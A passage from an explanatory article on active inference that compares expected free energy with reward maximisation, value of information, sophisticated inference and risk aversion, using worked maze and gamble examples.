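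Millidge and colleagues call the state and observation versions mathematically equivalent, but their derivation requires the preference model to have the same likelihood and posterior beliefs as the agent's ordinary model. Champion and colleagues prove that this is possible only if the preferred distribution of states is the same as the one the agent already expects. An agent that still has something to achieve does not meet this condition, so it helps to check which version a paper uses before comparing its results with another's.

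### Why G is not free energy moved into the future

The name suggests that G is variational free energy applied to future observations. Supporters have often argued for it on this basis, reasoning that if every living system minimises free energy, a system that plans must expect to choose plans that minimise free energy in the future. Millidge and colleagues point out that this argument doesn't establish which quantity counts as future free energy.

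The natural extension averages variational free energy over the observations that a plan might bring. Millidge and colleagues call the result the free energy of the future:

FEF = E_q[log q(s | o) − log p̃(o, s)]

The free energy of the future differs from G only in using q(s | o), the belief after the observation, in place of q(s), the belief before it. Subtracting G from it leaves E_q[log q(s | o) − log q(s)], the information gain. G is therefore the free energy of the future minus the information gain, so the exploratory term comes from how G is defined, not from extending free energy forward in time.

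Millidge and colleagues conclude that the free energy of the future discourages exploration. It splits into an accuracy term and a complexity term, and the complexity term is the information gain, counted as a penalty. Their conclusion is too strong for the sensor example, where a better sensor raises accuracy and complexity by the same amount, so all three sensors score 0.693. With exact beliefs and preferences over observations, the free energy of the future equals minus the pragmatic value, so it neither rewards nor penalises information for its own sake.

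The difference also affects what G bounds. Variational free energy is never less than surprise, and the free energy of the future is likewise never less than expected surprise. G, by contrast, lies below expected surprise when beliefs are accurate, and an agent can lower G by gaining information without making its observations less surprising. One possible defence of G is that information gain shrinks as the agent learns, so the two quantities eventually converge, and early exploration may help later. Millidge and colleagues accept this as a heuristic argument, but note that reinforcement learning researchers defend curiosity bonuses in the same way.

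As a replacement, they propose the free energy of the expected future, the KL divergence between everything the agent predicts and everything it prefers:

FEEF = E_q[log q(o, s) − log p̃(o, s)]

This objective equals G minus the ambiguity. An agent with this objective acts to make its predictions match its preferences. The objective also reduces to variational free energy once an observation has arrived, so an agent could use it for both perception and planning.

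Millidge and colleagues say that agents minimising this quantity would explore exactly as agents minimising G do, because both objectives contain the same information gain. But removing the ambiguity also removes the penalty for noisy observations. With exact beliefs and preferences over observations, only the risk over observations is left, and all three sensors score 0. Of the three objectives, only G favours the better sensor in this example.

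Supporters of active inference have since moved away from the original argument. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) explains "expected" as the average over future observations and traces the form of G to a derivation from physics. Champion and colleagues note that this derivation makes the formulations agree under conditions that include almost no sensory noise, which would leave the ambiguity term with nothing to measure.

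### Control as inference

Researchers in control theory and reinforcement learning had already found ways to treat planning as inference. In this approach, known as control as inference or planning as inference, a designer turns a reward r(s) into a preferred distribution of states proportional to e to the power λr(s), where λ is the preference scale. The agent then infers which actions would lead to the preferred states. In one form, KL control, it minimises the divergence between predicted and preferred states. This is the risk term of the state version of G, and it can be written as

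KL(q(s) ‖ p̃(s)) = −λE_q[r(s)] − H[q(s)] + constant

where H is entropy. A KL controller therefore maximises expected reward plus a bonus for reaching varied states.

Active inference adds the ambiguity term to the KL control objective. In a fully observed world, each observation identifies the state, so ambiguity is zero and G equals that objective. The two can differ in a partially observed world. In the sensor example, a KL controller with no preference between the two states would be indifferent between a perfect sensor and a useless one, because a reading does not change the state.

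Control as inference is also known to be too optimistic. Suppose an agent that wants to be rich can buy a lottery ticket. If it assumes that it will end up rich and infers what it probably did, it may conclude that it bought a ticket and won. It is then treating luck as something it can choose. In 2024 Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues proposed a correction that penalises uncertainty about which action to take in each state, so that a plan gets credit only for what its actions can bring about. This makes the agent plan properly for reward, but gives it no reason to seek information for its own sake.

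### Recovering G with added terms

Recent work has tried to bring G back within ordinary variational inference. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* keeps the usual free energy and changes the generative model. It multiplies the model by a preference distribution and by three further factors, which it calls epistemic priors:

- The prior on plans favours those that could lead to many different states. It supplies the entropy that turns a preference for good states into risk.
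- The prior on states favours those with predictable observations, which supplies the ambiguity term.
- The prior on states and observations together favours observations that would teach the agent about unknown parameters, meaning fixed facts about its world, such as which arm of a maze holds a reward. The paper calls this kind of information gain novelty.

Minimising the free energy of the enlarged model then amounts to minimising

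expected G + complexity + constant

The complexity term measures how far the agent's beliefs, including those about its own actions, move from what the original model predicts. Minimising this total is therefore not quite the same as choosing the plan with the lowest G.

An ordinary prior is fixed before inference begins, but these three depend on q, the distribution that the agent is still trying to compute. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, make this circularity explicit by rewriting the priors as entropy terms added to the free energy. They also show that the priors alone are not enough for planning, because the result still needs Lázaro-Gredilla's correction for optimism. Writing a for an action, s for the state before it, s′ for the state after it and θ for the unknown parameters, the terms they add at each step are these:

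| Objective | Terms added to plain variational inference |
|---|---|
| Plain inference | none |
| Expected reward | H(a given s) |
| Risk | H(a given s) − H(s′ given s, a) |
| Expected free energy | H(a given s) − H(s′ given s, a) + 2H(o given s′, θ) − H(o given s′) |

The factor of 2 in the last row arises because H(o given s′, θ) appears in two terms. The first is the ambiguity, which is H(o given s′, θ) itself. The second is minus the novelty, which equals H(o given s′, θ) − H(o given s′), because knowing the parameters makes observations more predictable by exactly the amount that observations reveal about the parameters. Nuijten and colleagues call the first row "KL control", whereas Millidge and colleagues use that name for the risk term.

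These results show that G can be written as a variational objective, but not that variational inference leads to G, since the researchers chose the extra terms to obtain it. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) had already described the drive for information as an entropy term added to the variational objective. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) needs four epistemic priors in a model with three groups of unknown parameters, adding one for each factor of the objective that the model lacks. All this fits the earlier finding by Millidge and colleagues that free energy alone contains no reward for information.

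Experiments that remove the added terms show what each contributes. One used a T-shaped maze in which a cue reveals which of two arms holds the reward. Over 200 runs, the agent with epistemic priors always visited the cue and always found the reward. Two versions without them never visited the cue and chose the right arm about half the time. But all the agents planned fixed sequences of actions, so the versions without epistemic priors could not take into account that seeing the cue would help them choose an arm. Neither was therefore a Bayes-optimal planner like the one that visits the lamp room in the four-cell maze.

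Nuijten and colleagues separated the effects of ambiguity and novelty by comparing their full method with an older one that has no novelty term. In Frozen Lake, a grid with hidden holes, a scan makes the agent's sensors reliable for the rest of the run. Both methods learned to scan and succeeded about 96% of the time, because avoiding ambiguity was enough. In RockSample, the agent can check whether a rock is good before collecting it, but each check gives one noisy reading. The full method checked rocks and earned an average reward of 4.01, while the older one went straight to the exit for a reward of 1. An ambiguity term therefore does not always make an agent seek the facts that matter for a task.

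G is also limited by the usual definition of a plan as a fixed sequence of actions. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, describe a short route on which an obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage. The fixed plans "enter, then go left" and "enter, then go right" each fail half of the time, so the route looks bad, even though an agent that could enter, look and then choose would always get through. The same problem arose in a second maze from the 2026 work on epistemic priors, where visiting the cue sends the agent to a random location, so its next move has to depend on where it lands. Standard planning with G valued information but could not fully account for how the agent would use it, and it reached the goal in 61% of runs. A version that also valued information, but let later actions depend on the states reached, succeeded in 100%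 of runs.

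## Whether reward maximisers undervalue information

One of the main arguments for active inference starts from the fact that capable agents seek information. People consult maps, and a rat explores an unfamiliar place before it settles. On this argument, an agent that maximises expected reward should neglect information unless a designer adds a bonus for it, because expected reward is an average of rewards with no term for information. Expected free energy has such a term built in. Da Costa and colleagues (2024) argue along these lines and classify expected reward as an objective that is not sensitive to information. Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility*, write that a simulated utility maximiser "does not care about the information inferred".

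Nobody in the dispute denies that capable agents seek information. The formula for expected reward has no term for information, but an agent can seek it without one, as the planner in the four-cell maze does when it visits the lamp room. Gershman argues more generally that when an agent makes a sequence of decisions, preferences for information "will arise instrumentally" and need not be part of the utility function. Whether a reward maximiser neglects information therefore depends on how it plans.

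### What an observation is worth

In 1966 Ronald Howard defined the value of information as the reward a decision maker would give up to have an uncertainty resolved, for instance by a clairvoyant. It is the expected reward of choosing after the information arrives, minus the expected reward of choosing without it. In the four-cell maze, an agent without information finds the food half the time, and an agent with a clairvoyant always finds it, so perfect information is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The lamp is right nine times in ten, so seeing it is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The detour reduces the reward by 0.2, which leaves a net gain of 0.2.

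Information has value because it lets the agent fit its action to the situation. With the lamp, the agent can choose a different arm for each signal instead of having to choose one arm for both possible locations of the food. Free information can never lower the expected reward of an agent that plans correctly, since the agent could always ignore it.

Planning over beliefs applies this reasoning at every step. The value of a belief b satisfies

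V(b) = max over a of [r(b, a) + γ Σ p(o | b, a) V(b′)]

where r(b, a) is the expected immediate reward of action a, the sum runs over the possible observations o, and b′ is the belief that the agent would hold after a and o. Each observation leads to its own belief, and each belief has its own best next action. An observation that would improve later choices therefore raises the value of the action that produces it, without any term for information.

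*Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) contrasts active inference, which optimises a function of beliefs, with reinforcement learning schemes that mostly maximise value as a function of hidden states. The contrast is fair for methods designed for fully observed worlds, but V is also a function of beliefs. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges that Bayesian reinforcement learning and POMDP control support exploration, but says they often introduce it as an additional component. That describes curiosity bonuses well, but the equation above has a single objective, with no term added for exploration.

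The value of an observation can differ greatly from the amount of information it carries. Suppose the agent in the four-cell maze has seen the lamp light up on the left and could take one more independent reading. The expected information gain is 0.146 nats. If the new reading agrees with the old one, the agent goes left as before. If it disagrees, the two arms are equally likely to hold the food, and going left is still as good as any other choice. The reading therefore has no value, because the chance of finding food stays at 0.9.

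In *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, Wei (2024) considers an agent that otherwise plans without later observations. He proves that the benefit of taking the next observation into account is at most a constant times the square root of the information gained from it. An observation that carries no information is therefore worthless, but the bound doesn't guarantee that a very informative one is worth anything.

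### The T-maze

Researchers in active inference often illustrate their case with a T-shaped maze. In Da Costa and colleagues' version, the agent starts in the middle and makes two moves, each to any of four locations: the middle, the bottom or one of the two top arms. One arm pays $1,000 for every step spent there, the other costs $1,000 per step, and the middle and bottom pay nothing. The agent doesn't know which arm is which, but it can find out from a coloured cue at the bottom.

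Their reward maximiser finds that every location has an expected reward of 0, so it picks its first move at random. A quarter of the time it stays in the middle and learns nothing. But this agent looks only one move ahead. Suppose instead that it plans both moves and lets the second depend on what it sees after the first:

- If it stays, it learns nothing, and its second move is worth 0 on average. The total is 0.
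- If it visits the cue, it earns 0 and then goes to the paying arm. The total is 1,000.
- If it tries an arm, it gains or loses 1,000, and either result reveals which arm pays. It then earns 1,000, for a total of 2,000 or 0 and an average of 1,000.

A reward maximiser that plans in this way never stays put. It is indifferent between the cue and an arm, but this doesn't mean it ignores information, because both moves reveal the same fact. They differ only in the spread of payoffs, which would matter to a risk-averse agent.

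Da Costa and colleagues report that their active inference agent visits the cue. They explain that the cue and the arms have less ambiguity than the middle, and that the cue and the middle have less risk than the arms. But this result does not follow from their definitions. Each of the maze's eight states combines a location with the identity of the paying arm. Before normalisation, the log-preferences are 1,000 for the paying arm, −1,000 for the costly arm and 0 elsewhere. (The signs are reversed in the paper, but this does not affect the first-move scores.) The normalising constant is 2e^1000 + 4 + 2e^−1000, whose logarithm is 1,000.693.

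Whatever the first move, the agent will know its location and remain uncertain, before it looks, about which arm pays. The entropy of the predicted state is therefore 0.693. The average log-preference before normalisation is 0 for every move, since an arm offers 1,000 or −1,000 with equal probability. The risk is 1,000.693 − 0.693 = 1,000 in every case. The ambiguity is zero, because in this maze the state always determines the observation. In the middle, for example, the agent sees only that it is in the middle, whichever arm pays. The scores for the first move are:

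| First move | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy | Information gain | Expected reward over two planned moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the middle | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Visit the cue | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.693 | 1,000 |
| Try an arm | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.693 | 1,000 |

All the first moves tie on expected free energy. The middle is less informative than the cue but no more ambiguous. Scoring fixed sequences of two moves does not break the tie either, because all sixteen have the same average preference and leave the same uncertainty. When observations are free of noise and preferences concern states, nothing in expected free energy favours information in a single step.

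The agent chooses the cue only under a further assumption. One possibility is that the loss is slightly larger than the gain, say −1,001 instead of −1,000, and that the second move can depend on what the agent sees. Da Costa and colleagues note that a penalty of 1,001 would lead a reward maximiser to the cue if the middle also carried a small penalty, but they regard such adjustments as hard to justify in complex environments. A reward maximiser that plans both moves would choose the cue without the penalty on the middle, because with a loss of 1,001, trying an arm is worth 999.5 on average and visiting the cue is still worth 1,000.

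One can also attach preferences to observations, as Sajid and colleagues do in their version of the maze. The correct arm yields cheese with probability 0.98, and the log-preferences are 6 for success and −6 for failure. The cue gives the full 0.693 nats of information, while an arm gives only 0.595 because the arm's outcome is slightly unreliable. All the first moves have the same average preference, so the cue has the lowest expected free energy, 0.693 nats below staying and 0.098 nats below entering an arm.

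The arms in this version are also absorbing, so the agent cannot leave an arm once it enters. Sajid and colleagues report that their utility maximiser was indifferent between visiting the cue and staying in the centre. Kuhn (2025) replies in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* that an expected utility agent would visit the cue. If the payoffs are 1 and −1, gambling on an arm is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, while visiting the cue and then collecting the reward is worth 1. This preference doesn't require risk aversion or a curiosity bonus. With the payoffs and probabilities that Sajid and colleagues used, visiting the cue first is worth 0.98 × 6 − 0.02 × 6 = 5.76, and gambling is still worth 0.

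The two papers disagree because the simulated agents chose among ten fixed plans, such as "cue, then left arm". The choice of arm in such a plan cannot depend on what the cue shows, so the plan's expected utility is 0 however informative the cue is. The utility maximiser did use the cue when it happened to see it, but its plans had not allowed for this. Kuhn also considers the version in which the agent can leave the arms. He confirms that an agent with linear utility is then indifferent between the cue and an arm, and shows that any agent whose utility is a concave power of the total reward prefers the cue.

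### Planning without later observations

Standard active inference uses fixed plans like those in the T-maze, and Wei analyses what this implies. Control theorists call this open-loop planning. The agent updates its belief and plans again whenever an observation arrives, but when it plans, it never takes into account that it will do this.

Wei compares three agents that all receive and use observations as they act. A Bayes-optimal agent maximises reward and takes later observations into account when it plans. A naive agent maximises the same reward but plans open-loop, without taking later observations into account. A standard active inference agent also plans open-loop, but adds information gain to the reward. Wei concludes that expected free energy approximates the Bayes-optimal policy through its information term. In a T-maze with absorbing arms, for example, the naive agent scores every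 plan at 0. The active inference agent scores going to the cue 0.693 higher than staying because of the information term, so it goes there, sees the colour and plans again with better knowledge. The information term partly makes up for the value that open-loop planning leaves out.

Wei's main theorem bounds how much expected reward each open-loop agent loses relative to the Bayes-optimal agent. The naive agent's bound is the sum of two parts. The first reflects how poorly the open-loop agent would rate the Bayes-optimal agent's actions, multiplied by the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ). The second grows with the largest possible reward, the information that the Bayes-optimal agent gains per step and the square of the horizon. The active inference agent's bound is the same minus an amount that grows with that information but only linearly with the horizon. When the horizon is long, this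 reduces the second part only slightly, by about 1% if γ is 0.99 and the largest reward is 1.

The theorem also needs strong assumptions:

- New observations must on average add at least as much to expected reward as they take away from the information still to be gained, so that curiosity does not distract the agent from its task.
- The active inference agent must do no worse than the naive one on the first part of the bound.
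- Neither open-loop agent may visit any situation vastly more often than the Bayes-optimal agent does.
- Every step must provide at least 2 nats of information.

The last condition is very demanding. The agent would have to learn two nats at every step, enough to single out one of about seven equally likely possibilities, whereas the T-maze offers 0.693 nats in total. Wei imposes the condition because the square root of twice the information is then no larger than the information, which lets him subtract the bonus from the bound. He describes the assumptions as conservative and notes that in many practical problems the value of information soon falls to zero, so the three agents behave almost alike. The theorem also compares only upper limits on losses, so a smaller upper limit for the active inference agent does not prove that it loses less in any particular task.

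### Sophisticated inference

A more direct remedy is to plan with later observations. Friston and colleagues call this sophisticated inference, borrowing the word "sophisticated" from economics, where it describes agents with beliefs about beliefs. For each possible action, the agent considers what it might observe, what it would then believe and what it would do next. The score of an action is its own risk and ambiguity plus the average score of the actions that would follow:

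G(b, a) = risk + ambiguity + average of G(b′, a′)

The average is taken over the possible observations and the agent's likely next actions. The calculation has the same recursive form as the equation for V. To keep the search manageable, Friston and colleagues stop following any branch whose action or outcome has a probability below 1/16.

In Da Costa and colleagues' T-maze, staying in the middle now scores 1,000 for each of the two moves, or 2,000 in total. After visiting the cue or an arm, the agent would know which arm holds the reward and could go there at a score of only 0.693, so starting with either scores about 1,000.7 in total. The agent therefore leaves the middle but is still indifferent between the cue and an arm, like the reward maximiser that plans both moves.

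Friston and colleagues introduce their method with a game that has the same structure as the maze with absorbing arms. They say it is designed to confound agents based on Bayesian decision theory, because "the expected payoff is the same for every sequence of moves". This is true of fixed sequences, but not of a plan to look first and then choose based on what is seen. Their method succeeds because it evaluates such plans.

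In one simulation, a rat has log-preferences of 2 for a reward and −2 for a punishment, and a cue indicates the rewarded arm correctly 95% of the time. When visiting the cue carries no penalty, both the sophisticated rat and one that looks only one move ahead visit it. When the penalty is 1, the one-step rat never leaves the centre, because the cue offers only 0.495 nats of information. The sophisticated rat still visits the cue because it takes into account what it will do afterwards. A reward planner would visit it too, since following the cue is worth 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 2 = 1.8, while choosing an arm without it is worth 0. The one-step rat's information bonus is too small because it depends on how much the rat would learn, regardless of the size of the reward.

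An agent whose plans account for what it will observe later already gives information its full value for the task, so it no longer needs the bonus to correct for undervaluing it. Wei points out that sophisticated inference would match the Bayes-optimal policy if it used only the pragmatic term, and that adding information gain breaks this equivalence. Friston and colleagues present the difference as an advantage. They say their method recovers Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning as a limiting case, and that expected free energy also leads the agent to seek information beyond what a particular task requires.

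### Information for its own sake

This leaves one real difference between the two objectives. If a designer turns rewards into preferences over observations with the preference scale λ, then according to Wei minimising expected free energy amounts to maximising

reward + (1/λ) × information gain

Suppose somebody has tossed a fair coin and covered it. The agent can give up some reward to look, but nothing it will ever do depends on the result. Looking provides 0.693 nats of information, so the agent will give up as much as 0.693 units of reward if λ = 1, 0.069 if λ = 10, and 6.93 if λ = 0.1. A Bayes-optimal reward maximiser gives up nothing, whatever the scale, because looking can't increase its reward.

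An active inference agent's curiosity therefore depends on the units of reward. Restating a payoff in cents instead of dollars multiplies it by 100. This makes no difference to a reward maximiser, but it makes an active inference agent a hundred times less willing to give up reward for information unless the designer also divides λ by 100. An information bonus of 0.693 is almost negligible in the maze with payoffs of $1,000, but it could determine which action the agent chooses in a task where the most rewarding action is better by only 0.1.

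According to Wei, the two objectives also treat uncertainty differently. For a reward maximiser, the value of a belief is convex, so an agent does at least as well on average when it learns more. The reward in expected free energy is concave, because an uncertain agent has more left to learn. This could draw the agent away from its task and towards situations in which it is uncertain. Wei's remedy is to set λ high enough for reward to outweigh information over the whole run.

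Whether an agent should pay to look at the coin depends on how the agent is judged. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* describes expected free energy as Bayes-optimal for both decision theory, where the aim is utility, and the design of experiments, where the aim is to learn. An agent that ignores the coin is missing something by that standard, but if the only aim is to collect reward, paying to look wastes money.

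### When an information drive pays

There are still two good practical reasons to build in such a drive. One is that exact planning over beliefs soon becomes infeasible. With four actions and two possible observations per step, a full search tree has about 33,000 branches after five moves and more than a billion after ten, whereas there are only about a million fixed sequences of ten actions. An agent that can search only the fixed sequences will miss the value of looking first, and a bonus for information can restore some of it. The bonus is an approximation, so it may be too small, as it was for the rat whose cue carried a penalty, or too large, as with the coin.

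The other reason is that an agent may not know its future tasks. Friston and colleagues placed a simulated rat in a grid of 64 cells, some of which gave it a mild shock, and gave it no preference for any location. When the rat valued information, it visited nearly every cell in 64 moves. Without the information term, it returned to its starting point after one move and stayed there. Staying was sensible if the rat would never have another task, but a map learned by exploring would have been useful if it later had to cross the grid.

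A reward maximiser can also prepare for later tasks if it knows roughly what they might be. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent will later have to name the face of the covered coin, for a prize of 100. Knowing the face would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 100%, an expected gain of 50, so the knowledge is worth 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 in advance. The problem is harder when the agent's designer cannot list the possible tasks or give them probabilities. General curiosity is then a reasonable default, though the amount implied by λ is not guaranteed to be right.

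Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, give a more exact account of when information helps an agent that must learn what its actions do. They measure regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the environment from the start. Early bad luck can make the best action look poor and lead a learner to stop trying it. To prevent this, many reinforcement learning algorithms raise each action's estimated value by the amount it might be underestimated.

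Information gain is a poor allowance for uncertainty because it shrinks too fast. When an action has been tried a hundred times as often, the typical error in its estimated value is ten times smaller, but one more trial yields about a hundred times less information. An agent that always picks the action with the highest total score can therefore permanently stop choosing the best one. The standard version, which chooses actions at random with probabilities that depend on their scores, avoids this problem but keeps making mistakes at or above some minimum rate. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that, with a fixed precision, the regret of either version can grow in proportion to the number of episodes.

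They correct the bonus by taking the square root of the information gain and multiplying it by the range of values at stake and a logarithmic factor. The corrected agent's average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. But if the reward function stays fixed, the agent's guarantee is no better than that of Bayes-UCBVI, a reinforcement learning algorithm whose allowance covers only the errors that matter for the current reward.

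The result changes when an opponent, or the agent itself, chooses new goals in response to the data collected so far. An allowance tailored to one reward can then fail, and the regret of Bayes-UCBVI can grow almost in proportion to the number of episodes. The corrected information bonus remains reliable because it does not depend on the goal. This supports the argument from unknown tasks, but goals fixed in advance, even ones the agent has not yet seen, cause no such difficulty for another standard algorithm. Reinforcement learning also has existing allowances that work for every reward at once, and Kandemir and Çelikok compare the corrected bonus to these.

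*Curiosity is Knowledge* (2026) gives a related guarantee for agents that choose where to take measurements. If the weight on information is large enough that at least one option's information outweighs its expected loss, a measure of regret at each step is at most the weight times the information gained. This result also depends on a suitable weight, which the definition of expected free energy does not specify.

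### Noise and other curiosity bonuses

Some curiosity bonuses in reinforcement learning reward an agent for observations it failed to predict. Such an agent can get stuck in front of a screen showing random static, since it never learns to predict the next image. Information gain avoids this problem because it leaves out ambiguity. Suppose the screen shows one of 256 patterns at random. Each pattern has a surprise of 5.545 nats, so an agent rewarded for prediction errors keeps receiving the bonus. Knowing the state of the world would not make the pattern easier to predict, so all the uncertainty is ambiguity and the information gain is zero.

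This protection depends on how the model represents the noise. If the pattern is part of the hidden state, and not just a random effect on the observation, seeing it resolves 5.545 nats of uncertainty about the state. If the pattern changes at every step, each new observation resolves that much again. Kandemir and Çelikok show that the term for information about hidden states can draw an agent towards random transitions in this way, and that the resulting regret can grow in proportion to the number of episodes even when the agent already knows the environment and its rewards. Seeking information about fixed parameters is safer, because that information runs out as the agent learns them.

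Reinforcement learning also offers ways to make an agent value information. In 2010 Araya and colleagues extended POMDPs to allow rewards that depend directly on beliefs, for tasks such as surveying an area, where the goal is to reduce uncertainty. Wei notes that one such reward, for ending up with a more certain belief, is convex and may therefore distract an agent less than information gain does. Information-directed sampling, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy developed for learning problems, chooses actions to minimise the ratio of squared expected regret to information gain. An action with an expected regret of 0.1 that provides 0.2 nats has a ratio of 0.05, so it is better than one with an expected regret of 0.3 that provides 0.5 nats, which has a ratio of 0.18. In its original form the method counts only information about which action is best, so an agent using it would give up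 no reward to look at the coin.

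## Risk, gambles and preferring a spread of outcomes

Da Costa and colleagues argue that minimising expected free energy makes agents averse to risk as well as sensitive to information. They argue that maximising expected reward, with or without an information bonus, does not make agents risk-averse, and that risk aversion matters wherever a mistake could be catastrophic, as in robot-assisted surgery. But "risk" means different things in active inference and economics, and an agent that minimises risk in the active inference sense may seek it in the economic sense.

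### Two meanings of risk and of ambiguity

In economics, risk is the spread of possible payoffs, and a risk-averse agent prefers a sure payoff to a gamble with the same average. Many people would accept a lower average payoff to avoid risk. Skalse and Abate give the example of choosing a certain $900,000 over an even chance of $2,000,000 or nothing.

In active inference, risk is the KL divergence from the predicted to the preferred distribution of outcomes. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) describes it as a measure of how far the agent expects to deviate from its preferred states. A plan can have a high risk in this sense even if its outcome is certain. If that outcome has a preferred probability of 0.01, the risk is 4.605 nats. A gamble whose odds match the preference distribution has a risk of zero.

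Ambiguity also has two meanings. For economists, a bet is ambiguous if its probabilities are unknown. In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg popularised in 1961, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Whichever colour wins a prize, most people prefer to draw from the first urn. In active inference, ambiguity is the entropy of an observation when the state is known. Suppose the hidden state is the number of red balls and the preferences concern the colour drawn. The first urn then has an ambiguity of 0.693 nats, the highest possible for two colours, because even an agent that knows the contents cannot predict the draw. If every number of red balls from 0 to 100 is equally likely, the second urn has an average ambiguity of only 0.495 nats, because many of the possible mixtures contain far more of one colour than the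 other.

Both urns offer the same overall chance of each colour, so they have the same risk over observations. Expected free energy is therefore 0.198 nats lower for the unknown urn, which is the information a draw would give about its contents. An active inference agent with this model prefers the unknown urn, which most people avoid.

Da Costa and colleagues compare minimising ambiguity to the streetlight effect, in which someone who loses their keys at night looks first under a streetlight because it is easy to see there. Suppose the keys are under the light with probability 0.2 and in the dark with probability 0.8, and there is time to look in only one place. If the keys are in the place searched, the person will always find them under the light but only half the time in the dark.

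| Where the agent looks | Chance of finding the keys | Ambiguity | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the light | 0.2 | 0 | 0.500 |
| In the dark | 0.4 | 0.555 | 0.118 |

A reward maximiser looks for the keys in the dark, but an active inference agent does so only if its preference for finding them is strong enough. If finding them adds v to the log-preference, this favours the dark by 0.2v, while the rest of the comparison favours the light by 0.382. The agent therefore looks under the light whenever v is below about 1.9.

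### A fair gamble

The simplest test of the claim about risk aversion is a fully observed world, where expected free energy is the same as the KL control objective. If the preference scale is 1, so that log-preferences equal rewards apart from a normalising constant, this is

G = −(expected reward) − (entropy of the outcome) + constant

The constant is the same for every action, so we can leave it out. A sure payoff of 0 then scores 0. A fair gamble on winning or losing 1 has the same expected reward but an entropy of 0.693, so it scores −0.693. Lower scores are better, so the agent prefers the gamble, which makes it risk-seeking in economists' terms. It would even turn down a sure payoff of 0.6 for the gamble, because the sure payoff scores −0.6.

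Strictly speaking, the agent is attracted to variety in outcomes, not to the spread of their payoffs. Entropy depends on how many outcomes are possible and how evenly the probability is divided among them, but not on how far apart their payoffs are. A fair gamble on winning or losing 1,000 also scores −0.693, as does a coin toss that sends the agent to one of two rooms that are both worth 0.

The size of this attraction depends on how the designer divides the world into states. Suppose the winner of the original gamble is equally likely to end up in a red room or a blue one. If the designer counts these as two states, each with a reward of 1, the entropy of the gamble rises from 0.693 to 1.040, and the gamble looks better even though the colour doesn't matter. The designer can avoid this by splitting the preferred probability of winning between the two rooms, but then the log-preferences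 no longer equal the rewards.

Kuhn tests the claim with a paraglider who must choose between two mountains separated by a chasm. The paraglider reaches the top of Mountain 1, which is 1 km high, with probability 0.6, and the top of Mountain 2, which is 1.5 km high, with probability 0.4. A failed climb ends in the chasm, with a reward of 0. The table adds a lower, safer hill that is not in Kuhn's example and omits the constant in G. Its last column gives the expected utility of an agent whose utility is the square root of the height.

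| Climb | Chance of success | Height in km | Expected height | Entropy | G | Expected square root of height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.673 | −1.273 | 0.600 |
| Mountain 2 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.673 | −1.273 | 0.490 |
| Safer hill | 0.9 | 0.667 | 0.6 | 0.325 | −0.925 | 0.735 |

The active inference agent and a reward maximiser with linear utility are both indifferent between the two mountains. The agent with the square-root utility prefers Mountain 1, and one whose utility is the square of the height prefers Mountain 2. When the hill is added as an option, the square-root agent ranks it first, while the active inference agent ranks it last because the result of the climb is too predictable.

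### Penalties for disasters

Supporters of active inference can reply that these examples use the wrong preferences. The KL divergence penalises a possible outcome more heavily the less probability the agent's preferences give it, and the penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Da Costa and colleagues have this property in mind when they say that minimising risk steers an agent away from disfavoured events. They call an agent risk-averse if it avoids choices that could bring a large loss even when the average payoff is neutral. They link this to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles.

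Suppose a disaster has a preferred probability of one in a million, which is a log-preference of −13.8. A plan with a 1% chance of disaster then has a risk of 0.082 nats, against almost zero for a safe plan, so an active inference agent avoids it. A reward maximiser that assigns −13.8 to the disaster and 0 to safety would give up 0.138 units of reward to avoid the same chance. The reward maximiser is more cautious because the dangerous plan's entropy offsets part of the active inference agent's penalty for it. The active inference agent even prefers a one-in-a-million chance of disaster to none, by about a millionth of a nat, because its prediction then matches its preferences exactly.

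Giving a disaster a preferred probability of exactly zero rules out any plan that might lead to it, because such a plan has infinite risk. If every plan might lead to it, the agent cannot rank them. A reward of minus infinity has the same effect.

The agent's caution thus comes from the size of the penalty, and a moderate penalty may not be enough. In the fair gamble, if winning has a log-preference of 1 and losing −2, the score is 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193, so the agent still gambles. It refuses only if the log-preference for losing is below −2.386.

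Da Costa and colleagues object to adjusting the penalty in the T-maze. They would rather keep the true reward and build risk aversion into the objective. But when log-preferences equal the true rewards, expected free energy does not produce risk aversion. The designer has to set the log-preference for the loss below its true reward, and has no more guidance on how low to set it than on how large to make the penalty.

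A concave utility function builds risk aversion into the objective without changing the payoffs, as Da Costa and colleagues want. Kuhn points out that economists have studied this approach since the eighteenth century, when Daniel Bernoulli applied it to the St Petersburg game. In this game, a player tosses a coin until it lands tails, and the prize starts at $2 and doubles with each head. The average prize is infinite, but a player with logarithmic utility values the game the same as a sure $4.

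An active inference agent could also have log-preferences that are a concave function of the payoff. With a large enough preference scale, the concavity would outweigh the entropy term in a gamble like the one above. Kuhn doubts that this fits the philosophy behind active inference, which starts from physics and has little room for utility functions that differ between agents. The St Petersburg game poses another difficulty, because a player who always wants more money would need a preferred probability that rises with every doubling of the prize, and infinitely many rising probabilities cannot add up to 1.

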